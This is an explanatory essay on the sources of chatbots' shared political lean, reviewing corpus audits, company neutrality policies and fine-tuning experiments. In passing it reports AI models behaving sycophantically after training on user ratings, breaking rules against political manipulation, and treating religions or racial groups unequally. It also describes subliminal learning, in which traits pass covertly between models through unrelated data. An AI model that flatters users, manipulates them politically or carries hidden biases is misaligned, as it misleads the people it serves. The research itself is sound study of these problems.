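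Both versions of the paper report the stances on particular policies of documents in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus, which allows a better-controlled comparison. In the older labels, 32% of the political documents supported a larger welfare state and 4% opposed it, which gives about +0.78 on a scale from −1 (all opposed) to +1 (all in favour). Newer models, given stricter instructions, labelled 1,427 documents as supporting it and 438 as opposing it, which gives +0.53. Support for environmental protection fell similarly. Both policies still had more support than opposition, but the size of the lean depended heavily on the labelling.

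### Blogs, newspapers and partisan sites

The documents' web addresses provide a check that doesn't require judging their content. In the earlier version of their paper, Ceron and colleagues looked at the 25 websites that supplied the most political documents in OLMo 2's data. Blogging services such as BlogSpot and WordPress were the top sources of both left- and right-leaning documents. In the pretraining corpus, blogs among these websites supplied 17% of right-leaning documents and 12% of left-leaning ones. Prominent news outlets supplied 7% of right-leaning documents and 11% of left-leaning ones.

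The contrast was much sharper in the more selective midtraining corpus, where blogs supplied 21% of right-leaning documents and 7% of left-leaning ones, while news outlets supplied 1% and 14% respectively. This suggests how companies that filter the web separately could all shift their training data in the same political direction. A filter that selects professionally edited prose over blog posts will tend to keep more left-leaning text, whatever its designers' politics. The overall effect in OLMo 2 was small, however, with the ratio rising from 2.8 to 3.1.

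Left-leaning and right-leaning documents also cover partly different topics. In OLMo 3's pretraining corpus, elections, courts, energy and the Middle East were common topics in both. Race, gender and housing were among the leading topics only in left-leaning documents, and markets, taxes and Christianity only in right-leaning ones. On shared topics, left-leaning documents tended to call for urgent change guided by science, while right-leaning ones stressed stability and national sovereignty.

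To check their classifier, Ceron and colleagues also counted documents from 94 news outlets whose politics human annotators had rated. In the three datasets they checked for the newest version, 80% to 86% of these documents came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) lean left.

The earlier version corrected for the unequal number of left- and right-leaning outlets. In OLMo 2's pretraining sample, the 74 left-leaning outlets supplied 2,624 documents, about 35 each, and the 20 right-leaning ones supplied 486, about 24 each. With equal numbers of outlets, the left's share would have been 35/(35 + 24), or 59%. Applying the same correction to the newest figures gives about 62%, 60% and 52%, so in one of the three datasets the average left-leaning outlet contributed hardly more than the average right-leaning one. The corrected share compares average outlets, but a model learns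 from all the text it gets. The uncorrected share is therefore the relevant one if the web simply has more left-leaning newspapers, though 94 outlets are too few to establish that it does.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also counted by source, but by their measure the web does not lean left. They studied FineWeb, another filtered version of Common Crawl, using ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check. In the 2025 release, strongly partisan right-leaning sources supplied 24.8% of the text and strongly partisan left-leaning ones 22.4%. In the 2020 release, the figures were 19.3% and 18.9%. These are presumably shares of the text from rated sources, since a quarter of the whole web is unlikely to be partisan news.

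The two findings can both be right, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's figures exclude moderately left-leaning newspapers, which supplied much of the left-leaning text in Ceron and colleagues' samples. Right-leaning text may be concentrated on openly partisan sites and blogs, and left-leaning text in mainstream publications. If so, the web's lean would partly be that of professional journalism, and how much of it reached a model would depend on how strongly the developer's filters favoured journalistic writing.

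A third audit, *From Data to Model in Bias* (2026), examined 15 political topics in C4, using a language model to judge texts from the perspectives of several invented people. It found strong left-leaning majorities on social questions such as abortion and gay rights, but a rough balance on economic ones. Chatbots lean left on economics too, often strongly. If C4 is typical of web corpora, web text explains chatbots' lean on social questions better than their lean on economic ones.

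Ceron and colleagues found an economic lean in OLMo 2's pretraining sample, where 2,134 documents opposed free-market policies and 681 supported them. But they took stances only from documents that the classifier had already labelled left or right, and it had labelled nearly three times as many left as right. Some of the imbalance on every policy therefore comes from that labelling.

### Similar opinions in corpora that do not overlap

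If each company's filters changed the politics of its corpus, the web-text explanation would predict differences between models instead of a shared lean. Ceron and colleagues could test this because they chose models whose corpora do not overlap. They used newer language models (Qwen3.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini) to label whether each political document supported or opposed eight broad policies. On 200 documents that people had also labelled, 77–78% of the models' labels were correct on average. The table shows the published counts converted to stances on the same scale from −1 to +1.

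| Policy | OLMo 2 pretraining | RefinedWeb | The Pile | OLMo 2 supervised fine-tuning | OLMo 2 preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger welfare state | +0.53 | +0.36 | +0.37 | +0.85 | +0.78 |
| Open foreign policy | +0.23 | +0.21 | +0.17 | +0.71 | +0.59 |
| Environmental protection | +0.60 | +0.59 | +0.54 | +0.94 | +0.89 |
| Liberal society | +0.58 | +0.52 | +0.51 | +0.94 | +0.85 |
| Law and order | −0.15 | −0.13 | −0.16 | −0.39 | −0.22 |
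| Free-market economics | −0.52 | −0.49 | −0.47 | −0.42 | −0.55 |
| Tighter public spending | −0.56 | −0.41 | −0.47 | −0.53 | −0.78 |
| Restricting migration | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.07 | −0.67 | −0.36 |

The three pretraining corpora are very similar. In each one, every figure is on the side that Ceron and colleagues count as left, and the policies come in nearly the same order. Across the eight policies, the correlation between RefinedWeb and the Pile is 0.997, and their correlations with OLMo 3's corpora are between 0.93 and 0.96. This is probably the paper's most important result for the web-text explanation. Three teams collected and filtered text separately and ended up with nearly the same pattern of opinion, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google may well have ended up with it too.

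However, a correlation measures only whether two corpora rank the policies similarly. If one corpus had exactly half the lean of another on every policy, the correlation would still be 1. Ceron and colleagues also tested the strength of the stances and found that the Pile differed significantly from OLMo 3's pretraining corpus on five of the eight policies, and RefinedWeb differed significantly from it on four. The corpora are therefore more clearly similar in the direction of their lean than in its strength.

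The fine-tuning data are more of a problem for this explanation because they show the same pattern as the web text, and show it more strongly on most policies. In the newest version, OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning data were significantly more one-sided than the pretraining corpora on five policies, and its preference data on three. The table's figures give a correlation of about 0.93 between the opinions expressed in OLMo 2's pretraining corpus and those in its supervised fine-tuning data, which makes the effects of the two hard to separate.

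### From the text to the model

The last step of the argument is that models adopt the opinions in their training text. Ceron and colleagues compared the documents' stances on the eight policies with the stances models took on statements from voting-advice websites, and found a correlation of 0.88. Models nearly always favoured the policies that the training documents favoured.

The correlation of 0.88 is based on only eight observations, so its usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.46 to 0.98. Testing more models adds little evidence when the models are closely related. The earlier version reported an average correlation of 0.87, but five of its seven model-dataset pairs were stages of OLMo 2. The correlation was 0.82 for Falcon 2 and a statistically insignificant 0.63 for Pythia. Base models answer such questions inconsistently, which may be why these two had lower correlations.

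It is also unclear whether a high correlation would rule out other sources. Environmental protection and equal rights for minorities are popular causes in most kinds of writing, while cutting public budgets is not. A model could learn this pattern from web pages, from example answers written by paid workers, or from the preferences of raters with ordinary educated opinions, so each source predicts the models' opinions about equally well. In the earlier version, the fine-tuned OLMo 2 models correlated with their fine-tuning data at 0.92–0.93, slightly above the 0.88 between the base model and its pretraining corpus.

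Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation does not establish cause. They still think pretraining plays the main role, partly because models lean in a similar direction before and after fine-tuning. To separate the causes, researchers have measured the probability that base models assign to texts from different parties, trained models further on partisan text, and varied the mix of sources in the corpus.

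The pretraining documents and the questions put to the models can differ in subject even when they fall under the same policy issue. In the earlier version, the documents were about evenly divided on an open foreign policy, but the models supported it. When the team read the texts, they found that the statements put to the models were mostly about the European Union, while the documents discussed subjects such as the war in Ukraine and American trade policy. With the newer labels, the same corpus scores +0.23, in agreement with the models, but the difference in subject remains.

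### A second test on Supreme Court cases

Narrower questions avoid some of these problems. *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) used 32 United States Supreme Court cases on subjects such as abortion, voting rules and the death penalty. Political scientists had already surveyed between 1,500 and 2,158 Americans about each case. One question was whether states could prohibit religious gatherings during the Covid-19 pandemic. The Court sided with the churches, as did 77% of Republicans but only 29% of Democrats. Xu and colleagues could therefore test whether models' opinions are closer to those in their training text than to those of the people surveyed.

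They put each case to eight fine-tuned models 30 times, in six wordings, and recorded how often the model agreed with the Court. They then searched five public corpora for documents containing keywords from each case. For a case about lethal injection, they found 206 documents in Dolma, the corpus used to train the first OLMo models. Llama 3 70B rated each document from 1 (strongly against the ruling) to 5 (strongly in favour), and they converted the average rating to a probability, which they used as the corpus's position on the case. Llama's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.68 with a human annotator's, not far below the 0.76 between two human annotators.

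Across the 32 cases, the two OLMo models' answers correlated with Dolma's positions at 0.63 and 0.57. These correlations are lower than the 0.88 for the eight policies, but 32 cases give a firmer estimate. The 95% interval for 0.63 is roughly 0.36 to 0.80. A correlation of 0.63 means the corpus's positions account for about 40% (0.63 squared) of the variation in that model's answers from case to case.

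Most models showed no significant correlation with the opinions of the people surveyed. GPT-4o and both OLMo models correlated significantly more strongly with three of the corpora than with any group of people. This partly answers the objection that models just repeat popular opinions. But survey answers can differ from what journalists and lawyers write, and the example answers used in fine-tuning are also written text.

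The pattern did not hold for every model. Llama 3 70B's correlation with RedPajama, a stand-in for its undisclosed corpus, was 0.53, which was not significantly different from its correlation of 0.48 with Democratic voters. T0, an older model, correlated significantly only with the public as a whole. BLOOMZ, a multilingual model, matched none of the corpora, perhaps because Xu and colleagues examined only English and much of the model's training text was in other languages.

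Every model except T0 and BLOOMZ also correlated with Dolma, RedPajama and a third web corpus, OSCAR, whether or not its developer had used them. This included GPT-4o and Google's Gemma, whose training data are secret. The web-text explanation predicts this, since the secret corpora should resemble the public ones. But a correlation with a corpus is then no evidence that the model learned its opinions from that corpus, and models that had acquired the same opinions in fine-tuning would correlate with it too.

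The corpora looked less uniform on these questions. Dolma, RedPajama and OSCAR agreed closely with one another, but C4 and the Pile agreed with them less, possibly because their creators had filtered them differently. But on the broad policies in Ceron and colleagues' study, the Pile showed nearly the same pattern of opinion as the other corpora, though not always with the same strength. Filtering may change a corpus's balance on particular disputes without changing the general direction of its lean.

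Xu and colleagues also looked for a link with OLMo's fine-tuning data and found no significant correlation. This is weak evidence against fine-tuning as a source, because the supervised fine-tuning data contained relevant documents for only 15 of the 32 cases and the preference data for only 10. Fine-tuning could also change a model's answers on abortion or voting even if neither topic appears in the data, for example by rewarding answers that sound fair and considerate.

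## The case that each provider's fine-tuning is the source

The web contains many conflicting opinions on whether abortion should be legal, and pretraining doesn't settle which one a chatbot should give. On this view, the company determines the chatbot's answer after pretraining, when it commissions example answers, chooses raters and decides which replies to reward.

The similarity of web corpora, the best evidence for the rival explanation, also supports this one. If three separately collected corpora contain nearly the same pattern of opinion, differences between models must come from somewhere else, and fine-tuning is the obvious candidate. Models differ by company and country, often in ways that suit their makers, and a small amount of further training can change how a model handles politics.

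### Nineteen models on 3,991 political figures

*Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues, 2026) compared 19 models from the United States, Europe, Israel, China, Russia and the Arab world. The researchers asked each model to describe 3,991 political figures, such as Edward Snowden, then showed it each description in a new conversation and asked how positively the text portrayed the person. They did this in each of the United Nations' six official languages that the model supported. GPT-4 tagged the figures with political positions, 61 in all, and the researchers averaged each model's ratings for each tag.

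One axis, running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism, accounted for 54.7% of the variation in these averages. Google's Gemini was far towards the progressive end, and two models from the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia were at the conservative end. American models answering in English were much more favourable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese, which were more favourable to Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders.

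That last comparison changes both the country and the language. The regional averages have the same problem to a lesser degree, because Russia's YandexGPT answered only in Russian and English, while Claude answered in all six languages.

The comparison among American models, all answering in English, avoids this problem. Gemini was more favourable than the rest to figures associated with inclusion, equity and sustainability, while Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance. These companies presumably trained on much the same English web, so the difference seems to come from what they each did themselves.

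However, the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, and Meta's resembled Gemini, which isn't how most people would group those companies politically. Buyl and colleagues did not separately measure what the companies' owners or staff believe, so their title claims more than they tested. They write that they did not aim to identify causes, and the "design choices" they suspect include what goes into the corpus as well as fine-tuning. They also tested only models from late 2024.

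More importantly for the shared lean, the regional comparison measures only how models differ. Before comparing regions, the team subtracted each tag's overall average, which removed whatever the models had in common. If all 19 models had praised environmentalists equally, this step would have removed the praise entirely.

### Model origin and prompt language

Lim and Röttger (2026), in *Bias in the East, Bias in the West*, separated the effect of a model's country from the effect of the prompt's language. They collected 13,374 news articles, half from American outlets about China and half from Chinese outlets about the United States, and drew 60 issues from them, 30 about each country. They put each issue into 100 writing requests from *IssueBench*, in three framings and two languages, producing 36,000 prompts. Two American and two Chinese models answered every prompt, and Gemini 2.5 Flash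 labelled the stance of each response.

The table shows net support in percentage points, calculated from the published percentages as the share of texts mostly or wholly in favour minus the share mostly or wholly against.

| Model | US issues, in English | US issues, in Chinese | China issues, in English | China issues, in Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini (US) | +11.6 | +19.0 | −22.2 | +13.4 |
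| Llama 3.3 (US) | +3.1 | +8.0 | −27.8 | −10.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (China) | −5.5 | −13.6 | −18.0 | +23.2 |
| Qwen3 (China) | −5.8 | −16.1 | −14.3 | +28.2 |

On American issues, both American models were favourable on balance in both languages, and both Chinese models were unfavourable. On Chinese issues, language made more difference than the model's country. In English, all four models wrote more against than in favour, and the Chinese models were only about 9 points less critical than the American ones. In Chinese, GPT-4o mini was 36 points more favourable than in English, which made it favourable on balance. The scores are rough because supporting an issue does not always mean supporting the country it concerns. For example, one of the "US issues" is China's publication of a report on American human rights.

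Lim and Röttger compared the effects of language and the models' country using the Jensen–Shannon divergence between mixes of stances. The average divergence was 0.066 when the language changed and the country was held constant, and 0.056 when the country changed and the language was held constant. The difference is small but statistically significant. Country mattered more on subjects such as American economic policy and influence in Latin America, while language mattered more on subjects such as Xi Jinping's approach to governance. On that subject, GPT-4o mini wrote mostly neutral texts in English and mostly supportive ones in Chinese.

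Fine-tuning does not easily explain this language effect. GPT-4o mini has the same weights whichever language the user writes in, and it seems unlikely that OpenAI set out to have it praise Xi in Chinese. A simpler explanation, which requires no decision by any company, is that the Chinese text it learned from is more favourable to the Chinese government. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, report six studies that support this mechanism, and conclude that governments that control their media already influence models' output through the training data.

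The same mechanism could explain part of the difference between countries, if Chinese companies train on more Chinese text. Lim and Röttger couldn't separate the effects of pretraining data from those of fine-tuning, and they say their findings on model origin are only descriptive. But comparisons of base and chat models have found national favouritism mostly after fine-tuning, which is evidence that fine-tuning is a source.

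A national bias is different from a left-right one, so DeepSeek and GPT can disagree about Taiwan and still agree about same-sex marriage. Lim and Röttger drew their issues from American coverage of China and Chinese coverage of the United States, where one would expect American and Chinese models to disagree most.

### What the companies say they want

If companies use fine-tuning to decide how their models handle politics, their published policies should help predict how the models behave. In those policies, the companies all say they want their models to be neutral.

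OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) says that ChatGPT shouldn't have political bias in any direction. The company wrote about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics from five political angles. On immigration, for example, the prompts range from a question about "racist border militarization" to one that begins with the claim that the country is being invaded. GPT-5 then graded the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. On a scale from 0 to 1, where lower is better, the older models' worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower.

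OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's real answers show any sign of bias, but most of ChatGPT's answers are not about politics. The grader was one of the models being tested.

Strongly worded liberal prompts made the models less objective than strongly worded conservative prompts did. Törnberg and Schimmel found that conservative askers moved models further. The two findings are compatible if models start left of centre and shift towards the asker's views. A liberal asker would then move them further from the centre, and a conservative asker would move them back across it.

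OpenAI's general rules for how its models should behave are in its public Model Spec. The version that OpenAI cites in the evaluation commits ChatGPT to being objective by default, with the user in control. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a reorganisation of the Spec around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions line by line and, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), judged the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

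According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), the company has used reinforcement learning since early 2024 to reward answers that fit a written list of character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to respect traditional values and institutions alongside more progressive viewpoints. Before each conversation on Claude's website, the model also receives standing instructions to behave in much the same way.

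To test the result, Anthropic gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for help with the same topic from opposite political sides. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether the two answers showed similar depth, engagement and evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

These scores reveal little about whether a model leans left, since a model can treat both sides equally well and still prefer one. They are better evidence that companies can train for a specific kind of fairness, and that at least four of the six models had it to about the same degree.

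Elon Musk, who founded xAI, has presented Grok as a truth-seeking alternative to politically correct chatbots. Although he is criticizing the other companies, truth-seeking is not an instruction to lean right, and as a stated goal it is fairly similar to OpenAI's commitment to objectivity.

Models also don't always follow their developers' written rules. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models against their developers' published rules. Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed Anthropic's rules 84% of the time on average. GPT-4.1 averaged 79% but did worse on some important rules, including the one on avoiding political manipulation. Fine-tuning can have unintended effects too. *SpecEval* recounts that OpenAI once made a ChatGPT model more sycophantic by training it on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

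### How far deliberate fine-tuning can move a model

Fine-tuning seems strong enough to override, or at least substantially change, what a model learned from trillions of tokens, as this explanation requires. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) credits David Rozado with showing that light supervised fine-tuning can put a model almost anywhere on the political spectrum.

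Phan and colleagues studied what they call covert bias, where a model takes no open position but treats the two sides differently. This is subtler than moving a model left or right. For example, GPT-5.5 wrote a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked in the same words to criticise Islam, it declined to make a blanket attack and criticised only particular laws and movements.

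The researchers measured this with 50 pairs of topics that play similar roles on the left and right, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model had to argue for and against each topic. The sentiment consistency score is higher when the two answers in a pair use similar rhetoric, and the helpfulness consistency score is higher when the answers are direct and substantial. A model can inflate either score alone by hedging about everything or by enthusiastically agreeing with every prompt, so the researchers trained for both.

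They started with Alibaba's Qwen3 14B, which is already a fine-tuned assistant, and used reinforcement learning on about 500 prompts for each goal. For the prompts about rhetoric, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each topic. It then placed Qwen's own answer on a scale from 1 (like the left-leaning one) to 5 (like the right-leaning one). The reward was

reward = *r*(balance) × *r*(helpfulness),

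where the first factor is largest at 3, the midpoint, and falls on both sides. The multiplication is important. If the two factors were added, the model could collect part of the reward by saying something bland. With multiplication, a useless answer earns nothing however balanced it is.

Sentiment consistency rose from 20.9% to 61.5% and helpfulness consistency from 51.6% to 95.1%, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. Both final figures were higher than those of every commercial model in the comparison. On Anthropic's paired requests, which are worded quite differently, Qwen rose from 82% to 98%. The training also changed Qwen's answers to questions unlike any in the training data. Before training, its choices between hypothetical outcomes implied a higher value for the lives of white people than for those of any other racial group tested. After training, the gaps were much smaller.

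About 1,000 prompts is far fewer than the 2.15 million requests in OLMo 3's supervised fine-tuning. The prompt count somewhat understates the amount of training, since reinforcement learning has the model answer each prompt many times, but it still suggests that a company could remove much of this kind of bias with relatively little training. Instructions alone did less. When Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published instructions on even-handedness, the models' rhetoric became more consistent, but they became less helpful by about the same amount.

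The model's policy preferences seem to have changed little. Phan and colleagues had Qwen choose between American policy proposals, before and after training, and compared its choices with politicians' positions. They describe its preferences after training as more centrist, but report that it stayed within the same range as before. This shows that a company can make its model write much more evenly about both parties without necessarily changing which policies the model prefers. It doesn't show that fine-tuning can't change those preferences, because Phan and colleagues hadn't trained Qwen to change them.

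Commercial models offer some evidence of the same flexibility. xAI had both the highest and lowest sentiment scores among the commercial models, 47.4% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 25.2% for Grok 4.3, so these two models differed more than any two from different companies. On Anthropic's paired requests, Grok 4 scored 96% in Anthropic's own test, while Grok 4.3 scored 53% in Phan and colleagues' test, although the settings may have differed. The political content of the web can hardly have changed that much between versions. Fine-tuning could easily have changed, but so could model size or the selection of pretraining data.

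### Why separate companies would end up in the same place

The main objection to this case is that it explains why models differ but not why they share a lean. Buyl and colleagues' regional comparison removes the shared lean by design, and Lim and Röttger measured disagreements between countries. DeepSeek is especially hard to explain because it also leans left, even though its developers work under a different government.

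Defenders can reply that separate companies might well write similar rules without consulting one another, because they face similar incentives. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell to many of the same employers, schools and governments. Any of them would face a scandal if its chatbot insulted a minority, but would only annoy users if it were slightly preachy. They also hear from similar critics. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design*, for instance, describes feedback sessions with users and civil society groups from across the political spectrum.

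Chinese models provide a little evidence for this. Buyl and colleagues found that Alibaba's model was more favourable than other Chinese models to figures associated with sustainability and disadvantaged groups, while Baidu's was more favourable to those associated with central planning. They suggest that Baidu builds for the domestic market and Alibaba for an international one. If so, the two companies' models differ politically because the companies have different customers, and the model built for foreign customers is closer to the Western pattern. But a company that wants foreign customers would probably also train on more foreign text, so the difference may not come from fine-tuning.

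A more serious weakness of the reply is that companies' published rules on politics, though similar, call for neutrality. If fine-tuning followed those rules, the models would converge on the centre. The rules can explain why several models now present both sides, but not why the models lean left.

The shared lean would therefore have to come from rules about something else, or from side effects. GPT-5.5's answers about religion suggest how this might happen. A rule against attacking vulnerable groups could make a model gentler with Islam than with Christianity, which in American politics looks like a left-wing bias even if OpenAI had no partisan aim. Any other company with a similar rule would get a similar result. Rewarding accuracy may have the same effect, since Phan and colleagues cite a study in which training for truthfulness itself produced a left lean. Such side effects seem a more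 plausible cause of the shared lean than several competing companies making the same political decision and denying it.

The incentive account also predicts that a company with different customers should be able to avoid the lean. Grok is at best a partial example, because its results in the Washington Post's test were mixed. Gab's chatbot Arya is harder for the account to explain. Gab had a clear incentive to avoid left-leaning answers, yet Arya often gave them, at least under the Post's tight word limit. Gab may not have trained Arya enough to change its lean, or the lean may have come from a model or training data that Gab got from someone else.

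## The case that providers' fine-tuning shares common ingredients

The third explanation for the shared lean is that companies fine-tune their models separately but may use much the same material: answers from one another's models, public datasets, ratings from similar people, and collections of facts meant to make models truthful. If that material leans left, the models will too, whatever the companies intend. Gab could have ended up with a left-leaning chatbot this way, by training it on material that other companies had produced.

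Shared fine-tuning ingredients would explain how companies that all promise neutrality release models that lean the same way. This explanation requires that several providers use the same ingredient, that the ingredient leans left, and that the lean carries over into the trained model. Experiments on open models have shown that the lean carries over for several ingredients. Whether the leading companies use the same ones is mostly conjecture, because they don't publish their fine-tuning data.

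### How similar the models' answers really are

If providers fine-tune on similar material, their models' answers should also resemble one another on subjects other than politics. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They converted each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, with 1 meaning identical.

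The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. For DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o it was 0.81, and their answers sometimes used the same phrases. When asked to describe a range of phone cases, both models wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our". Jiang and colleagues suggest that shared data pipelines or contamination from synthetic text might be responsible, but they didn't test either idea.

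These scores look high partly because Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which typically score about 0.11. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) made a stricter comparison with pairs of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. These pairs had a median similarity of 0.70 or 0.72, depending on how the researchers identified different ideas. The least similar pairs of models in the original study were therefore about as similar as answers that express different ideas. Much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request in the same language and format.

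Some similarity remains. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs of repeated answers from the same model scored above 0.8, two to three times the rate among the different-idea pairs. This is better evidence that models repeat themselves than that different companies' models resemble one another.

Neither team had a reliable sample of human answers for comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 15 newer models used a river in 80.5% of their metaphors for time, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. The models could have learned the comparison from the web without sharing any fine-tuning data.

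### Answers written by other companies' models

The best-documented shared ingredient is text from another company's model. For example, the Allen Institute trained OLMo 3 partly on answers from OpenAI's GPT-4.1. If such answers are biased, the new model learns the same biases by imitating them.

Fine-tuning a model on answers about one political topic can shift its views on others. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on questions and answers about economics that leaned left or right but were factually defensible. The model then shifted in the same direction on criminal justice, the environment and even cultural taste. The effect also appeared in Google's Gemma 3 and persisted when the researchers mixed in generic data. Accuracy on a maths test changed by no more than one percentage point, so a developer who checked only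 the model's abilities would probably miss the shift.

A company that copies a competitor's answers because they are good could therefore also copy some of its politics. But OLMo 3's developers published their data, and there is no comparable record for Claude, Gemini or GPT. Copying also can't explain where the lean began, since the first model in the chain must have acquired it some other way. So copying is a better explanation for the lean in models from companies that imitate the leaders than in the leaders' own models.

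### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Removing political answers from the copied text might not stop political bias from passing between models. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait through unrelated data, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure, in which researchers instruct a "teacher" model to love cats and then have it continue sequences of three-digit numbers. They discard any output that contains anything but correctly formatted numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest, without the instruction about cats. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before the fine-tuning.

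*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) says that Cloud and colleagues' theory assumes the teacher and student start from the same weights. A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose that learning to love cats changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. The teacher's outputs on the number task then differ from the student's by about *J*Δ, where *J* is the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. If the student learns by reducing the squared difference, its first step is proportional to *J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's change is proportional to Δᵀ*J*ᵀ*J*Δ = |*J*Δ|², which can't be negative. Imitating the teacher on numbers therefore tends to move the student's weights in the direction that made the teacher love cats. If the student has a different base model, its weights don't correspond to the teacher's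 and the argument fails.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each train their own base models. Under Cloud and colleagues' condition, a hidden preference could pass between two OpenAI models built from the same base, but not from GPT to Claude. Subliminal learning would then make each company's models more like each other, but not more like other companies' models.

Later experiments mostly support the condition that the teacher and student must share a base model, though there are exceptions. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer of preferences for cats, dogs or tigers between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), a Qwen model with a preference for cats generated a million number sequences. A second Qwen model trained on them named cats in 57–80% of its answers, while a Llama model trained on them did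 so in only a few percent, up from none. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested whether answers to unrelated instructions could transfer the skill of counting letters. The student gained 16.8 percentage points when it had the same base model as the teacher and almost nothing when it had a different one.

Tang and colleagues found transfer between models with different starting weights, training corpora and architectures, but it was much weaker than when a model taught a copy of itself. They counted a run as successful if the student assigned the target animal a higher probability than any comparable student without a biased teacher did. When a Pythia model taught a copy of itself, 97% of runs succeeded, and the typical successful run raised the probability by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% of runs succeeded, and the typical rise was 2.5 points.

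Transfer between different models was more reliable when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token instead of from its text. With this method, it occurred in 26 of 30 pairs. But a company can't easily train this way on a competitor's model. In *From Leniency to Suspicion*, AlDahoul and Zaki (2026) could get token probabilities from only one of the seven commercial models they tested.

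Ordinary prose is a more likely channel between companies, because it can still carry meaning after filtering. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites one study in which traits crossed between model families through prose, and another in which prose influenced a different model more readily than numbers did. Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they adjusted all of a model's weights instead of training a small add-on, while Tang and colleagues still observed it in a small model. Tang and colleagues tested preferences for animals, trees and colours, so it is a guess that a political lean would behave the same way.

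### Public datasets

Companies can also fine-tune their models on the same public datasets. The fine-tuning data that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned left more heavily than web text, but it came from only one developer. Researchers can also test reward models, because developers often train these on public collections of human preferences.

In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) gave three open reward models 13,855 pairs of political statements, each pair containing one left-leaning and one right-leaning statement on the same topic. All three models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the gap was wider for the larger models. An assistant trained to raise these scores would probably move left. The three models also differed in training data and method, so size may not explain the wider gap.

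Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, had seven open reward models score the possible answers to 493 survey questions and compared the scores with the answers of 60 groups of Americans. Some models matched people more closely overall than others, but the order of the groups, from closest match to furthest, was similar across models (the average rank correlation was 0.67 across all groups and 0.83 for political parties). The shared-ingredients explanation predicts this similarity, although three of the seven models came from one project, OpenAssistant. The models' scores were closest to the answers of Southerners with less formal education, which doesn't fit the idea that their training data simply teaches the opinions of educated liberals.

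AlDahoul and Zaki provide the clearest evidence that a public dataset can introduce the same bias into different base models. They tested for social class bias in fact-checking. Each model judged whether a social media post was true, given a profile of its author. The researchers varied the author's job and measured whether the model was less likely to judge a post true when it came from a line cook or warehouse worker than from an accountant or executive. They compared models before and after fine-tuning, using 1,792 claims that professional fact-checkers had rated.

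Doubt about lower-status authors increased in only two models, OLMo 2 32B and Tülu 3 70B. These have different base models but similar fine-tuning data, which the Allen Institute has published as part of its Tülu 3 recipe. Meta's fine-tuned version of Tülu 3's base model showed no increase. In OLMo 2, the change appeared during supervised fine-tuning. The effect was less than one percentage point, but it recurred in OLMo 2 on new sets of claims.

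So shared fine-tuning data, in this case a widely used public dataset, can give different base models the same bias. But one laboratory made both of the affected models, and none of the seven commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google expressed more doubt about lower-status authors than higher-status ones. The commercial providers may not use the recipe, or their other training may cancel its effect.

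### Raters and their instructions

Competing companies may hire similar people to judge model responses, even if they never share a dataset. According to *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025), developers of leading models combine millions of human preference judgements from public and private sources. The paper lists Scale AI and Appen among the suppliers of such data, and competitors could buy from the same one.

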